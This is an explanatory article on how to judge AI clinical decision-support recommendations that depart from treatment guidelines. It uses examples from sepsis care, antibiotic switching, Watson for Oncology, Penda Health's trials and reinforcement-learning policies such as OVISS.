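# Explaining AI Treatment Recommendations That Depart from Clinical Guidelines

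## Clinical guidelines, departures from them, and explanations

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Sometimes it recommends a different treatment from the one in the published guideline or the hospital's own instructions, and gives reasons. The difference is a departure, and the reasons are its rationale. The clinician then has two conflicting pieces of advice, often little time, and a few lines of text or a chart to help choose between them. How much weight the rationale deserves depends partly on how firm the guideline's advice is, which varies widely, and partly on how the software produced the rationale.

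### Guideline, protocol, standard of care

A clinical practice guideline is a published set of treatment recommendations that an expert body bases on reviewed evidence, but people often use the word more loosely. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,115 documents to build a test for language models (AI models trained to produce text), then dropped 1,323 of them, over a fifth, as lower-quality material such as consensus statements and position papers. Experts write those too, but often based on less rigorous evidence, so a "guideline" cited in a rationale may be one of these weaker documents.

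A protocol is a hospital's or service's own fixed instructions for treating a condition, usually based on a guideline. Some protocols cover a whole country, such as the *Brazilian Public Health System protocol for the diagnosis, treatment, and clinical monitoring* of acute ischemic stroke. A smaller example is the "hour-1 bundle", a set of steps that staff start within the first hour for sepsis, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for adults with sepsis, describes a randomised trial of the bundle in 872 emergency patients. With the bundle, patients received antibiotics 73 minutes sooner, but the effect on deaths was uncertain. The best estimate was a 19% reduction, though the data were compatible with anything from a halving to a 39% increase.

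A hospital protocol can be stricter than the guideline it is based on, so a recommendation can depart from the protocol while still following the guideline. The sepsis panel suggests at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and adds that clinicians should consider the individual patient when choosing the volume. If a hospital's protocol requires 30 mL/kg for every patient, software that recommends less for a patient with heart failure departs from the protocol, but arguably not from the guideline.

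The standard of care is a legal term for what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the same situation. Courts determine it case by case, and neither a guideline nor a protocol establishes it on its own.

### How a panel builds one recommendation

The sepsis panel, like many others, used the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* page lists the panel's 129 statements. One reads: "For adults with septic shock on escalating doses of norepinephrine, we 'suggest' adding vasopressin." Septic shock is sepsis in which the circulation is also failing, with a higher risk of death. Norepinephrine and vasopressin both raise blood pressure.

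That sentence has a population (adults with septic shock), a condition (the norepinephrine dose keeps going up) and an action (add vasopressin). The guideline uses "suggest" for conditional recommendations like this one and "recommend" for strong ones. It rates the certainty of the evidence here as moderate.

The panel starts from a question, which usually names a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes of interest (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). Here the comparison, which the finished sentence leaves out, is continued treatment without vasopressin. The reviewers then collect the studies and rate how far to trust the estimated effect. Randomised trials begin at high certainty and non-randomised studies of treatments at low, according to the fourth article in the same series (Guyatt, 2025). The full list of adjustments to these ratings is in *Co-produced evidence-based recommendations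 for cascade screening and secondary prevention in the relatives* of people with aortic disease. Reviewers mark evidence down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness (the studies concerned somewhat different patients or treatments), imprecision, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can mark observational evidence up when the effect is very large, when it grows with the dose, or when the likely confounding justifies it.

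Of the four resulting levels, "high" means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. "Low" means that they expect further studies to greatly change their confidence in the estimate, and "very low" means that any estimate is uncertain.

Panels judge the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. The panel considers certainty, the burdens on patients and what patients value, and gives more weight to cost, feasibility and equity when it thinks about whole populations. Finally, the panel votes. Prescott and colleagues required at least 80% agreement, with up to three rounds of voting for new or updated statements.

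The strength of a recommendation can therefore differ from the certainty of its evidence. Guyatt's general rule is that low certainty should lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. The sepsis panel nonetheless strongly recommends that patients with septic shock get antimicrobials immediately, ideally within an hour, on evidence whose certainty it rates very low. A Brazilian anaesthesiology guideline, *Consensus recommendations on perioperative mechanical ventilation strategies*, gives examples of what can justify a strong recommendation on such evidence: clear benefit, minimal risk, low cost, or no safe alternative. The vasopressin recommendation is worded more weakly, although its evidence is better. Anyone judging a departure needs both ratings, because contradicting a strong recommendation is different from contradicting good evidence.

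### What a weak recommendation leaves open

The sepsis panel switched from the term "weak" to "conditional" in 2026, but the meaning is the same. According to Prescott and colleagues, all or most patients would want a strongly recommended treatment, and clinicians should give it to all or most of them. Most patients would also want a conditionally recommended treatment, but a substantial proportion would not, and clinicians should weigh context, resources and the patient's view. The panel adds that conditional recommendations are less suitable for rigid performance metrics or enforcement.

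A panel that makes a conditional recommendation expects a sizeable minority of patients to do otherwise, but does not specify which ones. If software matched the recommendation in every patient, something would probably be wrong. For example, the 2026 panel suggests steroids for adults with septic shock, at low certainty. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* reads this as an eligibility boundary, which defines a group in which doctors may consider treatment but does not identify who in the group will benefit. Software that picks out individual patients is meant to do something that the guideline does not.

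Guidelines also rest on thinner evidence than an outsider might expect. Saito, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology*, reviewed 2,609 GRADE-rated statements from American societies and found high-level evidence for 13% of them, including 21% of strong recommendations and 0.7% of conditional ones. Cardiology uses a different scale, whose top level requires several randomised trials or one large one. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, reviewed 76 heart guidelines from Europe and the United States and found 14.1% of recommendations at that level and 46% at the level of expert opinion. In the adult sepsis guideline, four of the 129 statements have evidence rated "high", and one of those ratings covers only part of the comparison.

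It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Saito and colleagues call it impractical to run trials for every recommendation, and a panel can be right on modest evidence. Thin evidence for the guideline's option is also not evidence for the software's option. It makes it more plausible that a departure is correct, but harder to check whether it is.

Recommendations also change between editions. Guideline Central (2026) compares the 2021 and 2026 wording of the sepsis guideline. In 2021, the panel recommended norepinephrine as the first drug over all other vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels). In 2026, it only suggests norepinephrine over vasopressin, but still strongly recommends it over dopamine and some others. The same software advice can therefore contradict a strong recommendation in one edition and a conditional one in the next.

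### Four kinds of departure

The 2026 sepsis guideline has material for an example of each.

- A mistake: the software recommends a starch solution to restore the blood volume of a patient in septic shock, although the panel recommends against starches on high-certainty evidence.
- An exception that the guideline allows: the software recommends albumin, a blood protein, on top of the usual salt solutions (crystalloids) for a patient with cirrhosis, where the panel generally prefers crystalloids alone but accepts that albumin may suit such patients.
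- A case that the guideline does not cover: the software recommends methylene blue for a patient whose shock has resisted other drugs, a use on which the panel found insufficient evidence to make any recommendation.
- A claim that another treatment works better: the software recommends vasopressin as the first drug, where the panel suggests norepinephrine with low certainty.

The recommendation alone does not always show what kind of departure it is. "Start with vasopressin" might reflect a pattern in thousands of past cases, which would make it a rival claim about treatment. It might also be a mistake, caused by a gap in the data feed that hid the norepinephrine already running. A clinician would need to know why the software produced the advice to classify it.

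The borders also shift with new research. The panel's remark on albumin covers patients with cirrhosis and those who have already had large volumes of crystalloid. *Hyperoncotic Albumin (20%) Versus Crystalloids for Mortality in Adults with Sepsis*, a pooled analysis of trials, found no robust effect on mortality in sepsis generally but a larger and more consistent estimate in septic shock. The paper presents septic shock as the most defensible setting for the exception, while acknowledging that the mortality evidence remains of low certainty. Software that recommended albumin for every patient in septic shock would go beyond the panel's exception and rely on a competing claim that has some published support.

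A guideline may offer little help in a case it leaves open, such as the use of methylene blue. The panel reported that 69% of its members never or almost never use the drug as rescue therapy, 23% sometimes do, and the rest use it more often. But Prescott and colleagues state that such "in our practice" notes are not guidance. A rationale would therefore misreport the guideline if it presented the 69% as a recommendation against the drug or the other members' practice as support for it.

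### Four questions to ask of a rationale

Suppose the software recommends albumin and gives roughly this rationale: the patient has cirrhosis, has already received several litres of crystalloid, and falls under an exception in the 2026 sepsis guideline.

To confirm that the patient facts are right, somebody has to look at the patient, or at least at the record. The cirrhosis, for example, may be an old diagnosis that a later scan ruled out. A guideline can help only by showing which facts matter, because it contains no information about this patient.

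A rationale has source support if the guideline contains what is attributed to it. In this case, a reader can settle the question by checking the remark on albumin in the right edition of the guideline. The edition matters because the panel weakly favoured albumin in 2021 and reversed that position in 2026.

The third check is whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, whether or not they are good reasons. It is plausible if a clinician finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the software had learned from a hospital where one ward gave albumin to nearly everyone, and it recommended albumin because the patient was on that ward. The rationale about cirrhosis would then be plausible but unfaithful. It would also pass both earlier checks, since the patient does have cirrhosis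 and the exception does exist. The advice might still suit this patient, but the software would also recommend albumin for the next patient on the ward, who has a healthy liver, and the first rationale would not have warned the clinician. A faithful explanation ("patients on this ward usually receive albumin") would have been much less convincing but far more useful. Checking faithfulness requires testing the software rather than consulting a guideline, for example by changing the ward in the input and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

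A guideline partly answers whether a patient would do better on the treatment the software recommends. It covers what happens on average to patients of a certain type, and its certainty rating indicates how reliable that answer is. The recommendation against starches comes close to settling the question, while the one against vasopressin as the first drug leaves it largely open. When the software departs from the guideline because of some feature of the patient that the panel never examined, only evidence about what happens to patients treated each way can settle the question.

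### Three kinds of system, and automation bias

Some kinds of software make it easier than others to check whether the stated reasons produced the advice. In the oldest kind, people write the rules by hand, often by encoding a guideline as a series of conditions and actions. The rule the software applied is the reason for its advice, so it can give a faithful explanation by displaying that rule, though the rule itself may be wrong or out of date.

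A learned treatment policy is a rule for choosing treatments that an algorithm derives from past patient records. Nobody wrote down its reasons, so developers have to reconstruct them with a separate method, which may get them wrong.

A language model can write both the recommendation and its rationale in fluent prose. The rationale may be as plausible as a good colleague's note, but someone has to test separately whether it faithfully describes how the model reached the recommendation.

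Plausibility matters because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion when other evidence should have led to a different decision. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) argues that the design of most tools encourages this bias. It calls "decision support" a misnomer for software that presents a ready-made conclusion and at most justifies it with an algorithmic explanation, and says this tends to produce unwarranted reliance. As a perspective article, it gives a reason to expect this effect but does not measure it.

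Agreeing with a departure does not always show automation bias. A clinician who accepts albumin for a patient with confirmed cirrhosis, after checking the panel's remark, has followed the evidence, but one who accepts starch because the paragraph beside it reads well has not. Automation bias can also occur when the advice matches the protocol, as when a clinician gives the full 30 mL/kg to the patient with the failing heart because the screen shows that figure, despite the examination findings.

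## How a recommendation is compared with a guideline

To compare a recommendation with a guideline, both must be in the same form, with the conditions, the action and any exceptions set out separately. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England and Wales. NICE advises doctors to "consider" an urgent CT scan for patients who are at least 60, have lost weight and have at least one of seven other findings, such as back pain, vomiting or newly developed diabetes. The conditions are the age, the weight loss and at least one of the seven findings. The action is an urgent CT scan, "consider" gives the strength of the recommendation, and there are no exceptions.

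### The check, step by step

The next step is to match the patient's data to each condition, which can be true, false or unknown. Suppose a 63-year-old has lost weight and the notes do not mention back pain or any of the other six findings. The patient may have none of them, or nobody may have asked. A careful check reports the condition as unknown and lists the missing items so that someone can ask about them.

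The advice then falls into one of four classes, which the sepsis guideline can illustrate:

- **Recommended:** the patient meets the conditions of a statement that calls for this action, such as adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.
- **Allowed:** the guideline prefers something else or has no preference, but leaves room for this action, such as albumin for a patient with cirrhosis.
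- **Not addressed:** no statement gives a direction for this action in this patient, as with methylene blue.
- **Advised against:** a statement that applies to the patient opposes the action, as with starches.

The class should be reported with the strength of the guideline statement it is based on. Vasopressin as the first drug is also "advised against", but only by a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

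### From MYCIN to critiquing systems

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for bloodstream infections and meningitis. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was evaluating. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful because they were translations of the rules the program ran.

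William Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The rule did not include its reason, which is that tetracycline stains growing teeth. A doctor treating a child with a dangerous infection and few other options would need to know that reason to decide whether to break the rule.

MYCIN gave its own advice and left doctors to compare it with their own plans. ATTENDING, which Perry Miller built at Yale in the early 1980s, critiqued the doctor's plan instead. An anaesthetist entered the patient's problems and the intended anaesthetic, and the program wrote a prose discussion of the plan's risks and the alternatives.

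ONCOCIN, another Stanford program, helped doctors follow chemotherapy protocols, in which doses and delays depend on blood counts and earlier side effects. Its first version proposed a treatment that the doctor could override, but doctors found this annoying when the differences were small. In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted it so that the doctor entered a plan first and the program commented only on significant differences from its own. Someone had to decide in advance which differences were significant. A hospital could use the same method to list where a machine-learning model's advice departs from the protocol, by entering the model's plan in place of the doctor's.

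### Guidelines in computable form

MYCIN's rules worked only inside MYCIN. Arden Syntax, a format from around 1990, was meant to make such logic portable. Each module covers one decision and specifies the triggering event, the data, the logic and the action. But hospitals store results from the same blood test in different ways, and *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) notes that Arden lacked support for shared data models.

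The current standard, Clinical Quality Language (CQL), works with shared formats for patient data. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a record system uses it. A compiler turns the CQL into instructions that give the same result every time for the same data. A companion standard, CDS Hooks, lets the record system run those instructions at a set moment, such as when a clinician opens a patient's chart, and display the result as a card. Writing the CQL is slow and requires expertise. One project cited in *PathWISE* needed clinical experts to help write 296 rules.

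Several groups now have language models write the rules. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the diagnosis and staging sections of two NICE cancer guidelines. The model listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original sentence. On average, they judged 54.8% of the translations of the lung cancer guideline fully correct. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step scored 58.2%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The translations of both guidelines rarely contained invented content, and their most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also repeatedly failed to encode that a scan should be done before draining the bile duct.

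The pancreatic cancer rules did better when the researchers ran them on 20 written cases. On average, 89% of the rules the program triggered were correct, and it triggered 77% of the rules it should have. Most of the errors occurred when a language model extracted the patient's facts from the text. The cases triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested.

Xie and Du worked with 12 Chinese guidelines that cover SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. An expert checked 565 machine-written rules and found 80.1% correct. In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, the model had left out context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule that did not mention diabetes. A checker that used that rule would report departures in patients the guideline did not cover.

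These error rates are too high for anyone to use the rules without review, but a reviewer can find a bad rule and correct it once. It is harder to correct a language model that reads the guideline afresh for every patient. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on lung cancer cases, giving both the same patient data and disease stage. Fixed rules selected the reference treatment scenario in 79.9% of cases, and the best-prompted language model did so in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help overall. The study used only small models, so the gap may be much narrower with a leading one. The reference scenarios also came from clinicians' actual plans, which may have departed from the guideline.

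Agreement also depended on the quality of the patient data. In a related test, Lu and colleagues kept the rules unchanged but replaced structured patient data with a free-text summary and a stage the model had guessed, and exact agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7%.

### A worked example: from drip to tablets

Hospital patients with serious infections often start on intravenous antibiotics and later change to oral ones. Before 2022 there were no standard national criteria for the change, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Switching patients from IV to oral antimicrobials*, and hospitals wrote their own policies. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) then led a consensus process with 279 participants, which produced the 24 criteria in its *National antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch (IVOS) criteria for prompt switch for adults*. AI developers have also taken an interest in this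 decision. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) reports an experiment on the decision with clinicians.

Suppose a man with pneumonia has had intravenous antibiotics for 40 hours. Staff should consider switching him to oral antibiotics within 48 hours of the first dose. His symptoms are improving, and his temperature has stayed between 36 and 38°C for the past 24 hours, as the criteria require. His early warning score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, is falling, and his white cell count and C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation, are falling too. He has not vomited in the last day, can swallow and absorb tablets, and is likely to take them. A suitable oral drug is available, and he has no infection that needs special consideration, such as meningitis or an undrained abscess.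 The criteria therefore favour switching.

A model nonetheless recommends another day of intravenous treatment. Its stated reasons are that his CRP is still 95 mg/L, his pulse reached 108 overnight, the national criteria require a normal CRP, and patients like him recover better with the extra day.

| Claim | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CRP is 95 mg/L | Laboratory record | Correct |
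| Pulse reached 108 | Observation chart | Correct, but the national criteria count pulse only through the early warning score |
| The criteria require a normal CRP | Current UKHSA text | Wrong: CRP has to be decreasing |
| CRP and pulse produced the advice (implied) | Change those inputs and rerun the model | The criteria cannot settle it |
| Similar patients recover better with the extra day | Outcomes of comparable patients treated each way | The criteria cannot settle it |

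The criteria favour a switch, so the advice departs from them, but it is classed as "allowed" rather than "advised against" because under the criteria staff should *consider* a switch and review daily any patient who has not switched. The error about CRP removes one stated reason for the advice but does not show that the advice is wrong. If the advice does draw on evidence about similar patients, a clinician would need to see it, because the other reasons carry little weight under the national criteria.

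Under a local protocol, a pulse of 108 could be a reason to delay switching a patient from intravenous (IV) to oral treatment. For example, DBTH's *IV to oral switch policy* (2026), from an NHS trust in Doncaster and Bassetlaw, lists stable blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate as criteria for switching, as well as a lower early warning score.

### Where the check breaks

The temperature criterion is easy to program, but "decreasing" is not. A fall in CRP from 190 to 188 is a decrease, but few doctors would find it reassuring. A programmer therefore has to choose a minimum fall and a time interval, and the software applies numbers that the consensus process did not set. A literal requirement for a decrease also excludes a patient whose early warning score is already zero, since it cannot go lower.

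Such wording is common. Abioye and colleagues used language models to convert five NHS cancer flowcharts, with about 180 boxes, into Clinical Quality Language (CQL). The audit step raised 544 issues, including subjective terms, missing thresholds and contradictions. When a box could not be turned into a computable condition, the system entered "false" as a placeholder and flagged the box for clinicians. All the code compiled, which shows only that its syntax was valid. If someone overlooked a flag, no patient could follow a path that depended on that box.

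Missing data can cause the same kind of error without being flagged. The reasoning program that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact absent from the record as false. In the antibiotic example, the effect depends on how each criterion is worded. A patient whose temperature was not recorded fails the temperature criterion and stays on the drip, but a patient passes the vomiting criterion if nobody recorded vomiting. Bloodstream infection is one of the listed special cases, but if a positive blood culture has not reached the record, the program finds no such infection and favours a switch that may be dangerous.

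Version dates are of limited use because they don't show what changed in a guideline. The page history for UKHSA's *Antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch* (2022) lists an October 2024 update that added a plain-text version of the children's decision aid and some links. Software that compared only dates would wrongly report the adult rules as out of date. Somebody has to read what changed and then check whether the local protocol has been updated to match.

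Guidelines can also disagree with one another. Xie and Du cite an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent. In their own set of 12 guidelines, they found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposing advice for exactly the same patients. In another 115 pairs, the advice for a subgroup contradicted the general advice. The most common conflict, with 2,442 pairs, arose only in patients who met two separate sets of conditions at once. For example, chronic kidney disease may be a good reason to take an SGLT2 inhibitor, while low blood pressure is a reason to avoid one. Any advice for a patient with both departs from one of the rules. After a checker shows the conflict, a clinician has to decide which problem matters more.

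### Concordance and Watson for Oncology

Developers often summarise many such comparisons in one number:

Concordance = (cases in which the recommendation matches the reference ÷ cases compared) × 100%

Software's recommendations may be compared with a guideline, an expert panel's choices or the treatment patients received. If 90 of 100 patients should get the same drug, software that recommends it to everyone reaches 90% concordance but is wrong for all 10 patients who needed something else. Concordance also gives a harmless difference the same weight as a fatal one. Concordance with a guideline falls even when the software departs from it for good reasons.

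IBM's Watson for Oncology shows how much concordance depends on how it is defined. The system, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". In 2018, Somashekhar and colleagues reported 93% concordance with the tumour board of an Indian hospital in 638 breast cancer cases. They counted the board's choice as a match if Watson had put it in either of the first two groups. Treatments and guidelines had changed since the board's original decisions, so the board again reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's answers. The 93% includes these second decisions. The review was a reasonable way to allow for newer treatments, but because it covered only disagreements, it could raise the concordance rate and could not lower it.

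In a Chinese study by Zhou and colleagues (2019), recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology matched doctors' treatment choices in 96% of ovarian cancer cases and 12% of gastric cancer cases, where Chinese and American practice differ. Such a low match rate doesn't show which side was right, and even a high one didn't establish that the system was safe. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and training on a small number of hypothetical cases. IBM later discontinued the product.

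### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has used both hand-written rules and a language model to check clinicians' work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its record system in 2019–2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other quality programmes ran at the same time. The trees covered too few of the conditions seen in primary care.

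AI Consult, the later system, runs in the background and reviews the record whenever the clinician moves on from a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. Its instructions to the language model, GPT-4o, include a summary of relevant guidelines and details of Penda's practice. The model returns a colour, a rationale and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is a notice the clinician may open, and red is a pop-up the clinician has to acknowledge but can do so and still keep the original plan.

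The colours rank alerts by severity, so they do not correspond to the four classes of advice. A red alert may concern a drug that the guidelines recommend against, or missing vital signs. The model generates the rationale as new text instead of displaying a rule it applied, as MYCIN did, so a clinician who doubts the rationale has to go back to the guideline.

Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to AI Consult in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits and had 108 physicians rate a sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and helped analyse it. The raters worked from the written record, so better notes alone could account for part of the improvement.

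A later trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio favoured the AI group (0.77), but the range of plausible values, 0.55 to 1.08, included no effect. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one because failures were rare. Reviewers again rated the treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly.

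Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice.

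## How systems trained on patient records come to depart from protocol

Developers of a learned treatment policy usually give an algorithm thousands of old patient records and a way to score outcomes, without building in a guideline. The algorithm then finds which treatments tended to come before high scores. Its advice will resemble a protocol if most doctors followed it and their patients did well, but will depart from it if some doctors did something else and their patients scored better, whether or not the treatment caused the better scores.

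### How reinforcement learning chooses a treatment

Most such policies come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, but a program for intensive care has to learn from what doctors have already done because it would not be allowed to experiment on patients.

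*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the OVISS study, applied the method to the narrow question of when a patient with septic shock who is already on norepinephrine should also get vasopressin.

The **state** describes the patient at one moment. OVISS divided each hospital stay into up to 120 one-hour blocks. For each block, the state included 14 variables that could change from hour to hour, such as blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. It also included fixed facts such as age and weight.

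The **action** is the choice available in that state. Here the action was only whether to start vasopressin, and did not include the dose or a plan for stopping.

The **reward** is a number that scores what followed. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study on a website for intensive care doctors, lists the points:

| What happened | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient survived the hour | +1 |
| Lactate fell over the next six hours | +1 |
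| Mean blood pressure rose from below 65 mm Hg to 65 or more within four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose fell over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score, a 24-point measure of organ failure, fell over the next six hours | +3 |
| Patient died | −20 |

The **discount factor**, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. The algorithm adds up the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on from successive hours as

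total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

OVISS used γ = 0.99, so a death 48 hours ahead takes about 12 points off the total instead of the full 20. With γ = 0.90, it would take off only about 0.1.

A **policy** assigns an action to every state. To find a good one, the algorithm estimates a value Q for each action in each state:

Q(state, action) = expected value of [reward now + γ × highest Q in the next state]

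The algorithm starts with a rough guess of each action's value, called Q, and recalculates it from the patient records until the values settle. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q.

### Why the result can differ from any guideline

A policy has to give an answer in every state, including those where a panel might leave the question open. If Q is slightly higher for starting vasopressin than for withholding it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min (micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute), the advice is to start, even if no panel chose that dose as a threshold.

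The reward also leaves out things that a panel considers. Prescott and colleagues found that adding vasopressin possibly increases digital ischaemia, in which fingers or toes lose their blood supply. They estimated nearly a threefold increase, with a range from a slight reduction to an almost tenfold increase. The OVISS reward has no term for this harm or for the price of the drug.

The reward function includes a term for lowering the norepinephrine dose, which vasopressin does well. Medscape's *Vasopressin May Promote Lower Mortality in Septic Shock* reports that in VASST, the largest trial of adding vasopressin, patients on the drug needed significantly less norepinephrine, but deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly. Starting vasopressin early could therefore increase the reward without improving survival.

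The point values can also produce odd rankings. The Bottom Line compares a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours with one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. If only survival and death count, both score 24. With the discount, the patient who died scores about a point higher. The other terms would often separate the two, since a recovering patient's organ scores improve, but the example shows how much depends on the chosen values. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the components equally, the results were no longer statistically significant.

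### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known earlier system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They trained it on about 17,000 intensive care stays. It sorted patients into 750 states and, every four hours, recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward depended only on whether the patient eventually survived.

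On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Deaths were least common where the doctors' doses happened to match its advice, and the developers concluded that its treatments were on average better than those of human clinicians.

Russell Jeter and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They followed the recommendations through individual patients' stays and questioned whether the treatment made clinical sense. An average over thousands of patients shows little about whether the advice for one patient is steady from one four-hour block to the next. Four hours is also a long block, because doctors adjust vasopressors over minutes.

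Omer Gottesman and colleagues, in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), raised two more general problems. The records may lack information that influenced the doctors' decisions. Even a very large dataset may also contain few patients treated much as the new policy recommends, so the policy's estimated results may depend on a handful of people.

In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's developers, defined four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis treatment and used old patient records to compare how often the system and doctors made them. The system made fewer in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. The team then changed the reward to discourage hazardous advice and retrained the system. This helped answer the worry about dangerous doses, but it could not show that the remaining advice would save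 lives.

### What OVISS recommended

Kalimouttou and colleagues derived their rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals, in three separate datasets. In those external data, the rule's advice differed from what clinicians had done:

| At the start of vasopressin (medians) | Clinicians | Learned rule |
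|---|---|---|
| Share of patients started | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The largest difference is in the first row. The rule started the drug in nearly three times as many patients, but only an hour earlier at the median.

Practice also varied a lot between hospitals. Clinicians in the Boston dataset gave vasopressin to almost half of their patients, starting at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.28. In a dataset from 208 hospitals across the country, clinicians gave it to a fifth of patients, starting at 0.68. The algorithm needs this variation because if every doctor had followed the same protocol exactly, the records would contain no other treatment to compare it with. In Boston, the rule even recommended starting an hour later than clinicians did.

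For each hour, the researchers checked whether the clinician's action matched the rule's advice, then compared the odds of death in hospital between matching and non-matching care. The odds were lower with matching care, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Matching care was also associated with about half the odds of needing a machine to replace kidney function, but the odds of needing a ventilator were no different.

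The 0.81 comes from comparing hours when the clinician's decision matched the rule with hours when it did not. Matches included hours when the rule advised waiting and the clinician waited, so the figure does not measure the benefit of starting vasopressin early. A trial would instead compare patients treated by the rule with patients treated as usual.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested three simpler rules: start when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after shock begins. All three were associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' decisions. This doesn't establish that the learned rule's more complicated use of the data matters, because all three simpler rules wait until the patient is very sick or has been in shock for a long time. None is a simple early threshold, such as norepinephrine above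 0.2 µg/kg/min, which would have been a closer competitor.

### The guideline's wording on timing

The current sepsis guideline's suggestion to add vasopressin "on escalating doses of norepinephrine" does not specify a dose at which to start.

The panels have described their own habits instead. According to Medscape, the 2021 edition was the first to address timing, and noted that its panel usually started vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min. In the 2026 edition, 85.1% of panel members reported adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is rising. Those who use it start at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, and the middle half of their answers ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. Prescott and colleagues then describe the OVISS figures as similar to the panel's, but did not count the study among the evidence for the recommendation.

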